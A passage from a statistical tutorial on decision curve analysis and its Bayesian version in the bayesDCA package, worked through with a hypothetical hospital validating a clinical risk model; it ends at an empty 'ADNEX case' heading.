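# Bayesian decision curve analysis: deciding whether a clinical risk model should replace current practice

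## What a decision curve measures

Decision curve analysis is a statistical method for judging whether using a clinical risk model would lead to better treatment decisions than doing without it. A clinical risk model is a formula that turns facts about a patient, such as age and blood results, into a predicted probability of disease. The method scores each way of deciding whom to treat by its net benefit, which counts the treated patients who have the disease and subtracts a penalty for the treated patients who don't. Vickers and Elkin (2006) introduced the method in *Decision curve analysis* with a surgical example. Before operating on a man with prostate cancer, a surgeon has to decide whether to remove the seminal vesicles too, but a pathologist can confirm that the cancer had reached them only by examining the tissue afterwards, as *Using the weighted area under the net benefit curve*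 explains. Use of the method has grown fast, and *Optimizing Clinical Decision Making with Decision Curve Analysis* reports more than 3,400 results for its name in the medical database PubMed for 2022.

Suppose a hospital is considering a risk model. Its statisticians have run the finished model on the records of 1,000 of the hospital's own patients, none of whom were used to develop it. This is external validation, and it is a much fairer test than reusing the developers' patients, because a model's predictions usually look about right for the patients it was built on. Of the 1,000 patients, 100 had the disease, so the prevalence is 10%. The hospital can treat everyone, treat no one, or treat the patients whose predicted risk is high enough. An existing test or a clinician's judgement would be a further strategy. "Treat" here may mean a drug, an operation, a biopsy or a referral.

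The risk threshold, *t*, is the lowest predicted risk at which a patient or clinician would choose the intervention. If *t* is 5%, the model puts 688 patients at or above the threshold, of whom 88 have the disease (true positives) and 600 do not (false positives). Below the threshold are 12 patients with the disease (false negatives) and 300 without it (true negatives). The model's sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease who are at or above the threshold, is therefore 88%. Its specificity, the share of patients without the disease who are below the threshold, is 300 out of 900, or 33%.

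Those two percentages are hard to interpret, and counting correct decisions doesn't help. Using the model leads to the correct decision for 388 of 1,000 patients, while treating no one is correct for 900 but leaves every sick patient untreated.

### The exchange rate

Weather forecasters ran into this problem in 1884. J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps had published a set of tornado forecasts that were 96.6% correct. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, recounts what followed. Within two months G. K. Gilbert had pointed out that anyone who forecast "no tornado" on all 2,803 occasions, without looking at a weather map, would have scored 98.2%. Later that year the philosopher C. S. Peirce published a two-page reply, *The numerical measure of the success of predictions*, which included a formula for the average profit per prediction. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable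 treatment positioning* writes it out in modern notation. With a profit *P* on each true positive and a loss *L* on each false positive, the average over *n* predictions is

(*P* × TP − *L* × FP) / *n*

In medicine hardly anyone can put a figure on *P* or *L*. But dividing through by *P* leaves only the ratio *L*/*P*, and the risk threshold is enough to fix that ratio. Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, give the argument in a few lines. Take a patient whose risk of having the disease is *p*. Treatment brings the profit *P* with probability *p* and the loss *L* with probability 1 − *p*, so it is worth having when *pP* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*. A patient whose risk is exactly *t* is indifferent, because that is what the threshold means. For that patient *tP* = (1 − *t*)*L*, and so

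*w* = *L*/*P* = *t* / (1 − *t*)

The weight *w* is the harm of one false positive relative to the benefit of one true positive. At a threshold of 5%, *w* is 0.05/0.95, or 1/19. Someone who would accept treatment at a 5% risk, but no lower, in effect considers one missed case as bad as 19 unnecessary treatments. At 10% *w* is 1/9, and at 20% it is 1/4.

*Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (Millard, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025) defines the profit in this derivation as the value of treating a person who has the disease minus the value of leaving that person untreated. The threshold therefore already accounts for how well the treatment works. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a drug that prevents heart attacks but, in 1% of the people who take it, causes a side effect as harmful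 as a heart attack. If the drug cuts the risk of a heart attack by a fifth, the threshold is a risk of 5%, where benefit equals harm because a fifth of 5% is 1%. If it cuts the risk by only a tenth, the threshold rises to 10%.

Most thresholds are chosen less formally than this. Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models, molecular markers*, suggest asking a doctor how many biopsies would be worth doing to find one aggressive cancer. An answer of ten means a threshold of 10%. Their hypothetical urologist gives that answer, then sets a range around it. Nobody should have a biopsy at a risk under 5%, partly because about 4% of biopsies cause an infection, and hardly any patient would refuse one at a risk above 20%. Sometimes the threshold comes from a guideline. The cancer models in *Development and external validation of prediction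 algorithms to improve early diagnosis* use 3%, in line with current UK guidance.

### Net benefit, with numbers

Peirce's formula divided by *P* is the definition of net benefit:

NB = TP/*n* − *w* × FP/*n*

The threshold does two jobs in it. It determines which patients count as positive, and through *w* it determines how much each false positive costs. False negatives do not appear, though they are not free, since every missed case is one true positive fewer. An equivalent form uses the rates that diagnostic studies usually report:

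NB = sensitivity × prevalence − *w* × (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

Treating everyone means a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero, so its net benefit is prevalence − *w* × (1 − prevalence). Treating no one produces no positives of either kind and has a net benefit of zero. The ceiling is the prevalence itself, which only a perfect model would reach. For the hospital's 1,000 patients at a threshold of 5%:

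| Strategy | TP | FP | FN | TN | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the model | 88 | 600 | 12 | 300 | 0.088 − 0.600/19 = 0.0564 |
| Treat all | 100 | 900 | 0 | 0 | 0.100 − 0.900/19 = 0.0526 |
| Treat none | 0 | 0 | 100 | 900 | 0 |

The model's net benefit is 0.0038 higher than that of treating everyone. Net benefit is measured in true positives per patient, so this gain is equivalent to 3.8 extra true positives per 1,000 patients with no change in false positives. Multiplying the gain by 19 converts it to 72 fewer false positives per 1,000 patients with no change in true positives. Vickers and colleagues recommend reporting the reduction in false positives when treating everyone is the usual practice.

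Both are net figures. For every 1,000 patients, a hospital that switched from treating everyone to following this model would spare 300 people unnecessary treatment but miss 12 cases it used to treat. If one missed case counts as much as 19 unnecessary treatments, the 12 missed cases cancel out 228 of the 300, which leaves 72. The 3.8 expresses the same net gain in cases and does not mean that the hospital would find 3.8 more of them.

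The sum also leaves out the burden of running the model. This may be close to zero if the predictors are already in the patient's record. If they are not, the analyst can subtract a "test harm", which is one divided by the number of patients a doctor would be willing to test to find one case if the test were perfect. For a magnetic resonance scan before prostate biopsy, Vickers and colleagues (2016) suggest about 30 patients, which gives a harm of 1/30, or 0.033. If the model needed a test with that harm, the harm would be almost nine times the hospital's gain of 0.0038.

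### Reading the curve

Patients differ in how much they fear the disease and the treatment, so one threshold is rarely enough. A decision curve repeats the calculation over a range of thresholds, with the threshold on the horizontal axis and net benefit on the vertical. The line for treat none is flat at zero. The line for treat all starts at the prevalence and slopes down because each false positive counts more heavily as the threshold rises. It crosses zero where the threshold equals the prevalence. At the hospital, the net benefit of treat all is 0.10 at a threshold of zero, 0.0526 at 5%, zero at 10% and −0.125 at 20%. The model's line is less predictable because changing the threshold changes both which patients count as positive and how heavily each false positive counts.

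At any given threshold, the strategy with the highest line is the best one. The model's line should be highest across the thresholds that reasonable patients and doctors might hold, and someone has to settle that range before looking at the plot. *Decision Curve Analysis*, the tutorial for the dcurves statistical software, shows why the range matters. In its example data on 750 patients with a cancer-related gene mutation, a family history of cancer has a clear statistical association with finding cancer on biopsy (odds ratio 1.80, p = 0.022). Yet using family history to decide whom to biopsy does better than biopsying everyone or no one only at thresholds between about 13% and 20%.

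Real curves often cross. *Robust and Explainable Bicuspid Aortic Valve Diagnosis Using Stacked Ensembles on Echocardiography* (2026) tests an AI model that looks for a common heart-valve defect on ultrasound. The model does better than treating no one at every threshold examined, but below about 23%, treating everyone does slightly better than using the model. That counts against the model only if someone deciding about this defect would use a threshold that low. According to the 2019 guide by Vickers and colleagues, when curves cross within the range of reasonable thresholds, the usual conclusion is that the benefit is unproven or holds only for people with particular preferences.

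The same guide warns against using the curve to choose a threshold. The threshold depends on the harms of the disease and the treatment, not on the model's performance. Some investigators find that their model does best between 30% and 40% and mistakenly conclude that doctors should treat patients whose risk is above 30% or 40%. Net benefit ranks strategies at one threshold, and Millard and colleagues show that comparing or adding up values from different thresholds requires extra assumptions about how much a true positive is worth to the people who hold those thresholds.

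*Why Decision Curves Go Above or Below Treat-All and Treat-None* (Hoessly, 2026) explains the position of a model's line with two checks. A model does better than treat none when the disease is more common than *t* among the patients at or above the threshold. It does better than treat all when the disease is less common than *t* among the patients below it. At the hospital, 88 of the 688 patients above the threshold (12.8%) and 12 of the 312 below it (3.8%) have the disease, so the model passes both checks at the 5% threshold, the second narrowly. The same checks can be applied to Finley's tornado forecasts. A tornado came on 28 of the 100 occasions when Finley forecast one and on 23 of the 2,703 when Finley did not, so the forecasts were more useful than always or never sheltering for anyone who would take shelter at a risk between 0.9% and 28%.

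The checks also explain how a marker with the hospital model's sensitivity (88%) and specificity (33%) can do worse than biopsying everyone. Vickers and colleagues give a hypothetical example for prostate cancer in the 2016 paper. Among 100 men, 25 of them with high-grade cancer, biopsying everyone has a net benefit of 16.7% at a threshold of 10%, compared with 16.4% for biopsying only the men with a positive marker. Cancer is more common in this group, so 3 of the 28 men with a negative result (10.7%) have it, and a doctor with a 10% threshold would want to biopsy them anyway. At a threshold of 5%, the difference in favor of biopsying everyone is larger.

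### Why a high AUC is not enough

Papers on risk models usually report the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, first. Hanley and McNeil showed in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* that the AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease ranks above a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect.

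The AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients. A doctor with a 5% threshold also needs the predicted risks to be calibrated, which means that about 5 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 5% should turn out to have the disease. Vickers and colleagues illustrate this by dividing every prediction from a prostate cancer model by ten. The AUC stays the same because the order of the patients does not change, but a man whose risk is 40% is now told that it is 4% and does not have a biopsy.

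Milder versions of this happen with real models. *Decision curve analysis: confidence intervals and hypothesis testing for net benefit* describes a comparison of two prostate cancer models, Sunnybrook and PCPT. Sunnybrook had the better AUC (0.67 against 0.61) but some miscalibration, and a clinician can't tell from those two facts which model to use, or whether to use either. Net benefit accounts for both discrimination and calibration. Hoessly explains that when predictions are too high, low-risk patients are treated, and at thresholds above the overall event rate the model can be worse than treating no one. When predictions are too low, high-risk patients go untreated, and at thresholds below the event rate the model can be worse than treating everyone. Vickers and colleagues cite an external validation in the United Kingdom in which the long-established Framingham model for heart disease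 had a net benefit of zero or less at a widely used cut-off, while QRISK, a model developed on British patients, did better.

Choosing the cut-off by a statistical criterion does not solve the problem. Rousson and Zumbrunn used data on 4,658 people to build a model of death from coronary heart disease within 30 years. They chose 30.6% as the cut-off because it gave the largest sum of sensitivity and specificity. This cut-off worked well for people whose own threshold was near 30%, but as their threshold moved away from 30%, the net benefit soon fell below that of treating everyone or no one.

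### Risk, preference and uncertainty

The model's net benefit is 0.0038 higher than that of treating everyone, but this lead depends on a handful of patients. If the model had missed 16 cases instead of 12, with the same 600 false positives, treating everyone would have had the higher net benefit. Four more missed cases could easily occur by chance in another sample of 1,000 patients.

How much this uncertainty should worry the hospital depends on its attitude to risk. The word "risk" is already used in this subject for the patient's probability of disease, which the model estimates, and for the preference that the threshold expresses. The 2016 paper by Vickers and colleagues and the dcurves tutorial both describe doctors and patients with low thresholds as "risk averse", meaning that they are keen not to miss the disease. Neither use concerns doubt about the model. A hospital is risk-neutral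 about that doubt if it picks the strategy with the highest expected net benefit, however uncertain the estimate, and risk-averse if it would give up some expected net benefit to make a loss less likely or less severe. Someone can have one kind of aversion without the other. A doctor with a threshold of 2% is very worried about missing disease but may still be content to adopt a promising model whose benefit is uncertain.

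Bayesian statistics gives the hospital a way to measure this uncertainty. The hospital starts with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible it considers each possible value of the model's sensitivity before looking at its own data. It may regard every value as equally plausible, or lean towards the figure that the developers reported. If the model then picks up 88 of 100 cases, the updated distribution, called the posterior, makes values near 88% much more plausible and a value of 60% hardly credible. Specificity and prevalence have posteriors too, and since net benefit at a fixed threshold depends only on these three quantities, it also has one. Cruz and Korthauer (2023), in *Bayesian Decision Curve Analysis with bayesDCA*, use the posterior for net benefit to assess which strategies are clinically useful, which one is best, how any two compare, and how much net benefit the hospital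 should expect to lose because it has to choose before it knows for certain.

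## How the posterior decision curve is computed

Cruz and Korthauer's method, which they distribute as the software package bayesDCA, starts from the same counts as an ordinary decision curve. At the hospital's 5% threshold, these are 88 true positives, 12 false negatives, 600 false positives and 300 true negatives.

### From counts to a distribution

The model in Cruz and Korthauer treats each patient as two tosses of a biased coin. The first toss determines whether the patient has the disease, and its probability is the prevalence, *p*. The second determines whether the patient's predicted risk reaches the threshold. Its probability is the sensitivity (Se) if the patient has the disease, and one minus the specificity (Sp) if not. Statisticians call a yes-or-no variable of this kind a Bernoulli variable. For any given values of the three unknowns, the probability of the hospital's results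 is

*p*¹⁰⁰(1 − *p*)⁹⁰⁰ × Se⁸⁸(1 − Se)¹² × Sp³⁰⁰(1 − Sp)⁶⁰⁰

The likelihood has a separate factor for each of the three unknowns. If the hospital's priors for them are independent, the posteriors are too, so the hospital can update each one separately.

The prior for each is a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1. Beta(*a*, *b*) has a density proportional to *x*ᵃ⁻¹(1 − *x*)ᵇ⁻¹ and a mean of *a*/(*a* + *b*). Multiplying this by one of the factors above only adds to the exponents, so the posterior is another Beta distribution, with the successes added to *a* and the failures added to *b*. By default bayesDCA uses Beta(1, 1), which is flat: every value between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. The hospital's posteriors are then

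- prevalence: Beta(101, 901), with a mean of 10.1%
- sensitivity: Beta(89, 13), with a mean of 87.3%
- specificity: Beta(301, 601), with a mean of 33.4%

The posterior for net benefit has no equally simple formula. The software therefore draws a random value from each posterior, puts the three values into the net benefit formula, and repeats this 4,000 times. Three of the hospital's draws might look like this:

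| Prevalence | Sensitivity | Specificity | NB, follow the model | NB, treat all | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 90% | 33% | 0.0723 | 0.0684 | 0.0039 |
| 9.5% | 81% | 34% | 0.0455 | 0.0474 | −0.0019 |
| 9.0% | 88% | 33% | 0.0471 | 0.0421 | 0.0050 |

Treat all needs no draws for sensitivity or specificity, which are 100% and zero by definition. Over many draws, the results settle at these values:

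| | Posterior mean | Standard deviation | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| NB, follow the model | 0.0564 | 0.0093 | 0.039 to 0.075 |
| NB, treat all | 0.0535 | 0.0100 | 0.035 to 0.074 |
| Gain over treat all | 0.0029 | 0.0037 | −0.005 to 0.009 |

Repeating the calculation at every threshold, with the counts for that threshold, produces the posterior decision curve. The software plots the mean as a line and the credible interval as a band around it. The calculation uses only a few counts, so it usually takes less than a second, however many patients there are.

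### How much a flat prior matters

The hospital observed a gain of 0.0038, but the posterior mean is 0.0029. Nearly all of the difference comes from the prior for sensitivity. Beta(1, 1) has the same effect as adding two imaginary patients with the disease, one whom the model detects and one whom it misses. That changes the share of missed cases from 12 in 100 (12%) to 13 in 102 (12.7%). The same prior also raises the prevalence slightly, so each percentage point of missed cases reduces the gain a little more.

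A flat prior is an assumption about the model, even though people often call it "vague" or "uninformative". Under this prior, a sensitivity of 10% is as plausible as one of 90% before seeing any data. That is unrealistic for a reasonable model at a 5% threshold, where most patients count as positive.

Cruz and Korthauer found that their default priors had no noticeable influence on net benefit when there were about 100 events (patients who have the disease). The hospital has exactly 100, and the model's net benefit is 0.0564 with or without the prior. The gain, however, is a small difference between two much larger numbers, so the change of 0.0008 due to the prior is more than a fifth of it. That change is still well within the posterior standard deviation of 0.0037, so the choice of prior is a smaller source of uncertainty here than the sample size.

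A hospital that knows something about the model can use a different prior. The supplement to Cruz and Korthauer describes each prior by its mean and its "sample size", the number of patients whose data would carry the same weight. Suppose the developers reported a sensitivity of 90% at this threshold, and the hospital treats that as equivalent to data from 50 of its own patients. The prior is Beta(45, 5), the posterior is Beta(133, 17), and the mean gain rises to 0.0044. The hospital chooses the number 50 by judging how similar the developers' patients were to its own.

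The package also has a ready-made "informative" prior that changes with the threshold. As the threshold rises, fewer patients count as positive, so sensitivity has to fall and specificity has to rise. The prior is based on this general rule, so it contains little information about the hospital's particular model. By default, the prior mean for sensitivity is 99% at the lowest threshold and 1% at the highest, and the means for specificity are the reverse. Both priors are flat over the middle of the range. They are weak, and each carries the weight of at most five patients. For one simulation, Cruz and Korthauer used stronger priors with the weight of ten patients each, with a mean sensitivity of 75% and a mean specificity of 25% at the 5% threshold. If the hospital used those, its mean gain would fall to 0.0024, because 75% is well below the 88% sensitivity it observed.

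Outside data on prevalence are safer to add. They are essential in a case-control study, where researchers choose how many patients with and without the disease to include, so the sample can't be used to estimate prevalence. Analysts usually insert a single figure from elsewhere and treat it as exact. In bayesDCA they can enter the outside counts instead, and the uncertainty in those counts carries through to net benefit. In the package's source code (*R/dca.R*), the outside counts replace the sample's own prevalence data and are not added to them. In the August 2023 version of that file, the help text describes the inputs as the number of people with the disease and the number without it, but the code treats the second number as the total. Entering 100 and 900 as the help text describes would therefore give a prevalence of about 11%, not 10%.

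If the hospital knew the prevalence exactly, it would have no uncertainty about the net benefit of treat all, but the standard deviation of the gain would fall only from 0.0037 to 0.0034. Most of the uncertainty in the gain is about how many cases the model misses.

### Why overlapping intervals mislead

In the hospital's results, the credible intervals for the model (0.039 to 0.075) and treat all (0.035 to 0.074) overlap almost completely. A reader who saw only these intervals would probably conclude that the data can't distinguish the strategies.

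The bands are wide mainly because the prevalence is uncertain, and the prevalence is the same for both strategies. If it is really 11.5%, there are more cases to find and both net benefits are higher. If it is 9%, both are lower. The correlation between the two net benefits across the draws is about 0.93, and most of the shared variation cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. If the curves really were independent, the standard deviation of the gain would be

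√(0.0093² + 0.0100²) ≈ 0.014

The correct figure is 0.0037, so judging the gain by the two separate bands makes it look almost four times as uncertain as it is. The hospital's gain is still uncertain when calculated correctly, but in other cases the bands overlap even though the gain is clear. Cruz and Korthauer's example is ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk of ovarian cancer, tested on 2,403 patients. At a threshold of 6%, its band overlaps the one for treat all, but the correlation is 0.98 and the gain is 0.014, with a credible interval from 0.009 to 0.018.

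The same thing happens with ordinary confidence intervals. In *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests*, Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008) analyzed 740 men who had been advised to have a prostate biopsy. At a threshold of 15%, the intervals for net benefit overlapped, running from 0.092 to 0.167 for biopsying everyone and from 0.128 to 0.196 for following their full model. But the interval for the difference ran from 0.017 to 0.049, entirely above zero. They recommended choosing a few important thresholds in advance and reporting the interval for the difference at each. They advised against drawing bands around every curve, mostly because the plot becomes hard to read.

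Clinical papers still draw conclusions from whether the models' confidence bands overlap. *Routine Blood Indicators Combined With Sleep Questionnaires* (Wang, Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested several models for identifying cognitive impairment in people with Parkinson's disease. The full model had the highest or nearly the highest net benefit at thresholds from 10% to 60%. Wang and colleagues advised readers to interpret its apparent superiority cautiously because its confidence band was wide and overlapped those of the other models. Caution may well be right with a test set of 105 patients, but the overlap is not a reason for it. When they compared the models' AUCs, Wang and colleagues used a test designed for models evaluated on the same patients. An interval for the difference in net benefit would have accounted for the shared patients in the decision curves too.

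### Two models tested on the same patients

Comparing a model with the treat-all strategy requires only one sensitivity and one specificity. When a hospital compares two models, it has to account for another source of correlation, because both models are likely to miss many of the same patients. For example, a patient with unusually mild symptoms may get a low predicted risk from both.

The method does not account for this. In Cruz and Korthauer, every strategy shares the same prevalence but has its own sensitivity and specificity at each threshold. As the article describes, the code in *R/dca.R* draws the prevalence once for all strategies, then draws sensitivity and specificity separately for each model. The article's argument that the parameters are independent holds for the prevalence, sensitivity and specificity of a single model, but not for the sensitivities of two models tested on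 the same people.

Suppose the hospital tests a second model on its 1,000 patients. The second model puts the same 600 healthy patients above the threshold but detects only 84 of the 100 cases. Both models detect 82 cases, the first alone detects 6, the second alone detects 2, and both miss 10. Only the eight cases on which the models disagree provide evidence about which is better. The first model's net benefit is 0.004 higher. With separate draws for each model, the standard deviation of that difference is about 0.0051, and the probability that the first model is better is about 78%. An analysis that tracks which models detected each case gives a standard deviation of about 0.0028 and a probability of 94%.

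So bayesDCA overstates the uncertainty about which of two models is better when they make similar mistakes, and understates it when they tend to miss different patients. In the ADNEX example, Cruz and Korthauer compared the model with a simulated diagnostic test. There was no clinical reason for the test's errors to coincide with the model's, so the problem may not have affected their results much. It would matter more when comparing two versions of the same model, or a model with a clinician who relies on the same blood test.

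The code also makes separate draws at each threshold. The band is still correct at any one threshold, but a single draw followed across thresholds may not form a possible curve. Its sensitivity can be higher at 6% than at 5%, even though every patient with a predicted risk above 6% is also above 5%. An analyst therefore can't use the draws to find the probability that a model is better over a range of thresholds.

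The Bayesian bootstrap avoids both problems. Sadatsafavi, Lee and colleagues (2022) used it for decision curves in *Value of Information Analysis for External Validation of Risk Prediction Models*. In each draw, it gives every patient a random weight and recalculates the net benefit of every strategy with the same weights, whereas the ordinary bootstrap resamples patients at random, picking some more than once and others not at all. A patient whom one model detects and another misses therefore counts for the first and against the second in every draw. In their example, one draw gives a net benefit of 0.0787 for the model and 0.0784 for treating all patients, while another gives 0.0936 and 0.1010.

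For the hospital's original question, the Bayesian bootstrap gives a mean gain over treat all of 0.0038, with a standard deviation of 0.0036. The spread is almost the same as in the Beta model, because the Beta model loses no pairing in this comparison. The mean stays at the observed value because the bootstrap adds no imaginary patients. But the bootstrap gives the hospital no simple way to include what it already knows about sensitivity or prevalence.

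### When few patients are near the threshold

The bootstrap, Bayesian or ordinary, can use only patients who are in the sample. Sadatsafavi and colleagues used validation data from 500 patients who had had a heart attack. The model predicted a risk of death below 1% for 13% of them, and no one in this low-risk group died. The model's sensitivity at a 1% threshold is therefore 100% in every draw, however the patients are weighted. In effect, the bootstrap gives no uncertainty about this sensitivity, even though the evidence that the model misses no deaths comes from only about 65 people.

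Cruz and Korthauer ran simulations to see how often this matters. They created large artificial populations in which 1%, 5% or 30% of people had the disease and the best achievable AUC was 0.65 or 0.85. The models they tested were deliberately miscalibrated, with predictions too close to zero or one, as happens when developers fit a model too closely to their own data. For each of the six combinations, they drew 1,000 samples, each large enough to contain 100 events on average, which meant about 333 patients at a prevalence of 30% and about 10,000 at 1%. They then compared the results from bayesDCA, using flat priors, to those from an ordinary bootstrap.

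A good 95% interval should contain the true net benefit in about 95% of samples. The Bayesian and bootstrap intervals both did so at almost every threshold in five of the six combinations of prevalence and AUC, and they were about equally wide. In the sixth, with a prevalence of 1% and an AUC of 0.65, the bootstrap intervals contained the true value less and less often from a threshold of 10% upwards, and almost never at a threshold of 75%. Very few people in that population have a predicted risk so high, and many samples contained none. With no positives to resample, the bootstrap estimate and the width of its interval are both exactly zero, while the true net benefit is slightly different from zero. The Bayesian intervals contained the true value slightly more than 95% of the time.

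Coverage near 0% is less serious than it sounds, because the errors were negligible in absolute terms and a clinic is unlikely to use a weak model for a rare disease with a 75% threshold. A 10% threshold for a disease with a prevalence of 1% is more realistic, and there the bootstrap already fell short with 10,000 patients. A more important limit is that the simulations report coverage for each curve separately. They do not measure how well the method performs for the difference between two strategies, which a hospital needs in order to choose between them and which the flat prior and the separate draws affect most.

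Cruz and Korthauer fitted a simple model to data from GUSTO-I, a large trial of clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks, and tested it on 500 held-out patients, 36 of whom had the event. As the threshold approaches the highest predicted risk in the sample, few patients have predicted risks above it, and the bootstrap curve and its interval shrink to zero. The Bayesian interval stays wide and moves below zero, which they interpret as a sign that the model is likely to do harm at high thresholds.

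That negative sign comes mostly from the prior. Suppose that none of the 500 patients has a predicted risk of 75% or more. The posterior for sensitivity is then Beta(1, 37), with a mean of 2.6%, and the posterior for specificity is Beta(465, 1), which implies a false positive rate of about 0.2%. At a threshold of 75%, a false positive counts three times as much as a true positive, so the mean net benefit is about −0.004. The sample contains no false positives at that threshold, so the negative value comes from the imaginary false positive that the flat prior adds. Cruz and Korthauer acknowledge that the prior has more influence in this region, and the package issues a warning when there are no events above a threshold. The wide interval reflects the uncertainty better than the bootstrap, which shows none, but a hospital should read it as a lack of data, not as evidence of harm.

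### Survival outcomes

Many clinical models predict whether something will happen within a certain time, such as death within five years. Some patients are censored, meaning that they leave the study or it ends before their five years are up, so the analyst can't simply count true and false positives. Cruz and Korthauer use a version of net benefit that depends on the share of patients whose predicted risk is above the threshold, *q*, and the probability, *S*, that a patient in this group is still free of the event at the chosen time.

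NB = *q*(1 − *S*) − *w* × *qS*

The share *q* has a Beta posterior, as before. For *S*, the method assumes that the times to the event among patients above the threshold follow a Weibull distribution, a standard curve with two parameters. The shape, *α*, determines whether the danger grows or declines as time passes, and the scale, *σ*, how quickly events occur. The probability of being event-free at time *τ* is

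*S* = exp(−(*τ*/*σ*)^*α*)

The article omits the minus sign from this formula. If *α* is 1.2, *σ* is 10 years and *τ* is 5 years, the correct formula gives a probability of 0.65, while the printed one gives 1.82, which is impossible. The omission is presumably a misprint, since the method's estimates in the simulations were close to the true values. With 40% of patients above a threshold of 10%, the correct probability gives a net benefit of 0.4 × 0.35 − 0.4 × 0.65/9, or about 0.11.

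The Weibull parameters have no simple posterior, so the software samples them with Markov chain Monte Carlo, which is slower and takes three to five minutes for a typical analysis. The results are also somewhat less reliable. In simulations with a 12-month horizon, coverage was above 90% in most cases but fell short of 95% at very high or very low thresholds, depending on the setting. Cruz and Korthauer suggest that a known bias in estimating the Weibull shape is responsible. Another possible reason is that the patients above a threshold are a mixture of people at moderate and very high risk, and a mixture of Weibull distributions is not Weibull. The simulated event times came from Weibull distributions, so real data could fit the assumption less well.

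The 2008 paper by Vickers and colleagues avoids the assumption by estimating *S* with the Kaplan–Meier method, which uses the observed event times and assumes no particular curve. In their simulations of 5,000 patients, with up to about 30% censored, the coverage of bootstrap intervals stayed between 94.5% and 95.6%. But Kaplan–Meier can't estimate survival beyond the last observed time. When few patients are above a high threshold, there may be none who were followed for long enough, and software that uses the method may then return no value for net benefit. The Weibull version can still produce a value by extending its curve, but that value depends on the assumed shape.

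The comparison with treat all may be a bigger weakness. For a yes-or-no outcome, the model and treat all share the prevalence, so their uncertainties largely cancel out. In the survival version, the net benefit of treat all depends on survival among all patients, and the model's depends on survival among those above the threshold. The article gives these separate parameters, and the code in *R/dca_surv.R* passes the two sets of survival times to the sampler separately. If the sampler also fits them separately, the draws for the two strategies are independent, even though every patient above the threshold is in both groups. The interval for the gain would then be too wide, just as treating the hospital's two curves as independent gave 0.014 instead of 0.0037. Fitting the patients below the threshold as well would solve this, because overall survival could then be calculated as the weighted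 average of survival in the two groups. Cruz and Korthauer leave those patients out, since the model's own net benefit does not depend on them.

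## The probability that a model is useful and the probability that it is best

At the hospital's 5% threshold, the credible interval for the model's gain over treating everyone includes zero, so the model may be the worse choice. The posterior draws used to compute the interval also give the probability that it is worse.

### Counting the draws

P(useful) is the posterior probability that a strategy has a higher net benefit than both treat all and treat none. For a model, it is

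P(useful) = P(NB of the model > the larger of NB of treat all and 0)

The software estimates P(useful) as the share of draws in which the model's net benefit is above zero and higher than that of treat all. In the three example draws for the hospital, the model's net benefit was always above zero, and its gains over treat all were 0.0039, −0.0019 and 0.0050, so it was useful in two of the three. Over 4,000 draws, it is useful in about 3,200, so P(useful) is about 80%. With that many draws, the simulation adds an error of about 0.6 percentage points, so decimals would not be meaningful.

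The model should be compared with the default strategies within each draw. An analyst who compared all the model's draws with treat all's average net benefit of 0.0535 would get a probability of only about 62%, because this ignores the fact that the two strategies share the same prevalence in each draw. When the threshold is close to the prevalence, it also matters that the model is compared with whichever default has the higher net benefit in that draw. At a threshold of 10%, treat all is better than treat none in the draws where the prevalence is above 10% and worse in the rest. The model has to beat the better one each time, so P(useful) can be lower than the probability of beating either one alone.

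P(best) is the posterior probability that a strategy has the highest net benefit of all those compared, including any other models and tests. The hospital is comparing only the model, treat all and treat none, so the model's P(best) is also 80%. Treat all has a P(best) of 20%, and treat none's is practically zero. Apart from ties, the P(best) values add up to 100%, but the P(useful) values don't have to because several strategies can be useful at once. Cruz and Korthauer report both because the best strategy may not be available everywhere. A clinic that can't run the best model still needs to know whether the second-best is worth using.

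The third quantity compares two strategies and asks for a minimum margin, *c*:

P(NB of strategy 1 − NB of strategy 2 > *c*)

Setting *c* to zero gives the plain probability that the first strategy is better. A positive *c* is useful when one strategy has a burden that the net benefit leaves out. For the hospital's model against treat all, the draws give:

| Margin *c* | Net true positives per 1,000 patients | Probability that the gain is larger |
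|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 80% |
| 0.001 | 1 | 72% |
| 0.002 | 2 | 63% |
| 0.005 | 5 | 31% |

If running the model had a test harm of 0.001, for example, the probability that it was worth running would be 72%.

The choice of prior affects these probabilities more than the small change in average gain might suggest. The flat prior gives an 80% probability that the model is useful, and the Bayesian bootstrap gives about 85% for the same 1,000 patients. The prior based on the developers' reported sensitivity of 90% gives about 92%. Compared with the flat prior, it lowers the probability that the model is worse than treating everyone from 20% to 8%, although the mean gain rises by only 1.5 true positives per 1,000 patients. A reader who sees only "P(useful) = 92%" can't tell how much of that confidence came from the hospital's own data.

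### One name for two quantities

The idea comes from *Random-effects meta-analysis of the clinical utility of tests and prediction models* (2018), in which Laure Wynants and colleagues combined results from several hospitals. According to Cruz and Korthauer, that article used the name P(useful) for both the probability of beating the two defaults and the probability of beating every competitor. Sadatsafavi and colleagues also define P(useful) as the probability that following the model is the best strategy. In their example of 500 heart attack patients, the model was ahead in 75.9% of the bootstrap draws at a threshold of 2%.

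That example has only one model, so the two definitions give the same number. They differ once a second model or an existing test is added to the comparison. A model could then be almost certain to beat treat all and treat none but almost certain to lose to the test doctors already use. To interpret a published P(useful), readers therefore need to know which strategies were compared.

Wynants and colleagues' probability is also for a different population, the patients of a new hospital that contributed no data. Each draw produces a plausible prevalence, sensitivity and specificity for such a hospital, based on how much these varied among the hospitals in the study. The 80% in the running example is for the hospital's own patients and doesn't account for variation between hospitals.

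### The ADNEX case

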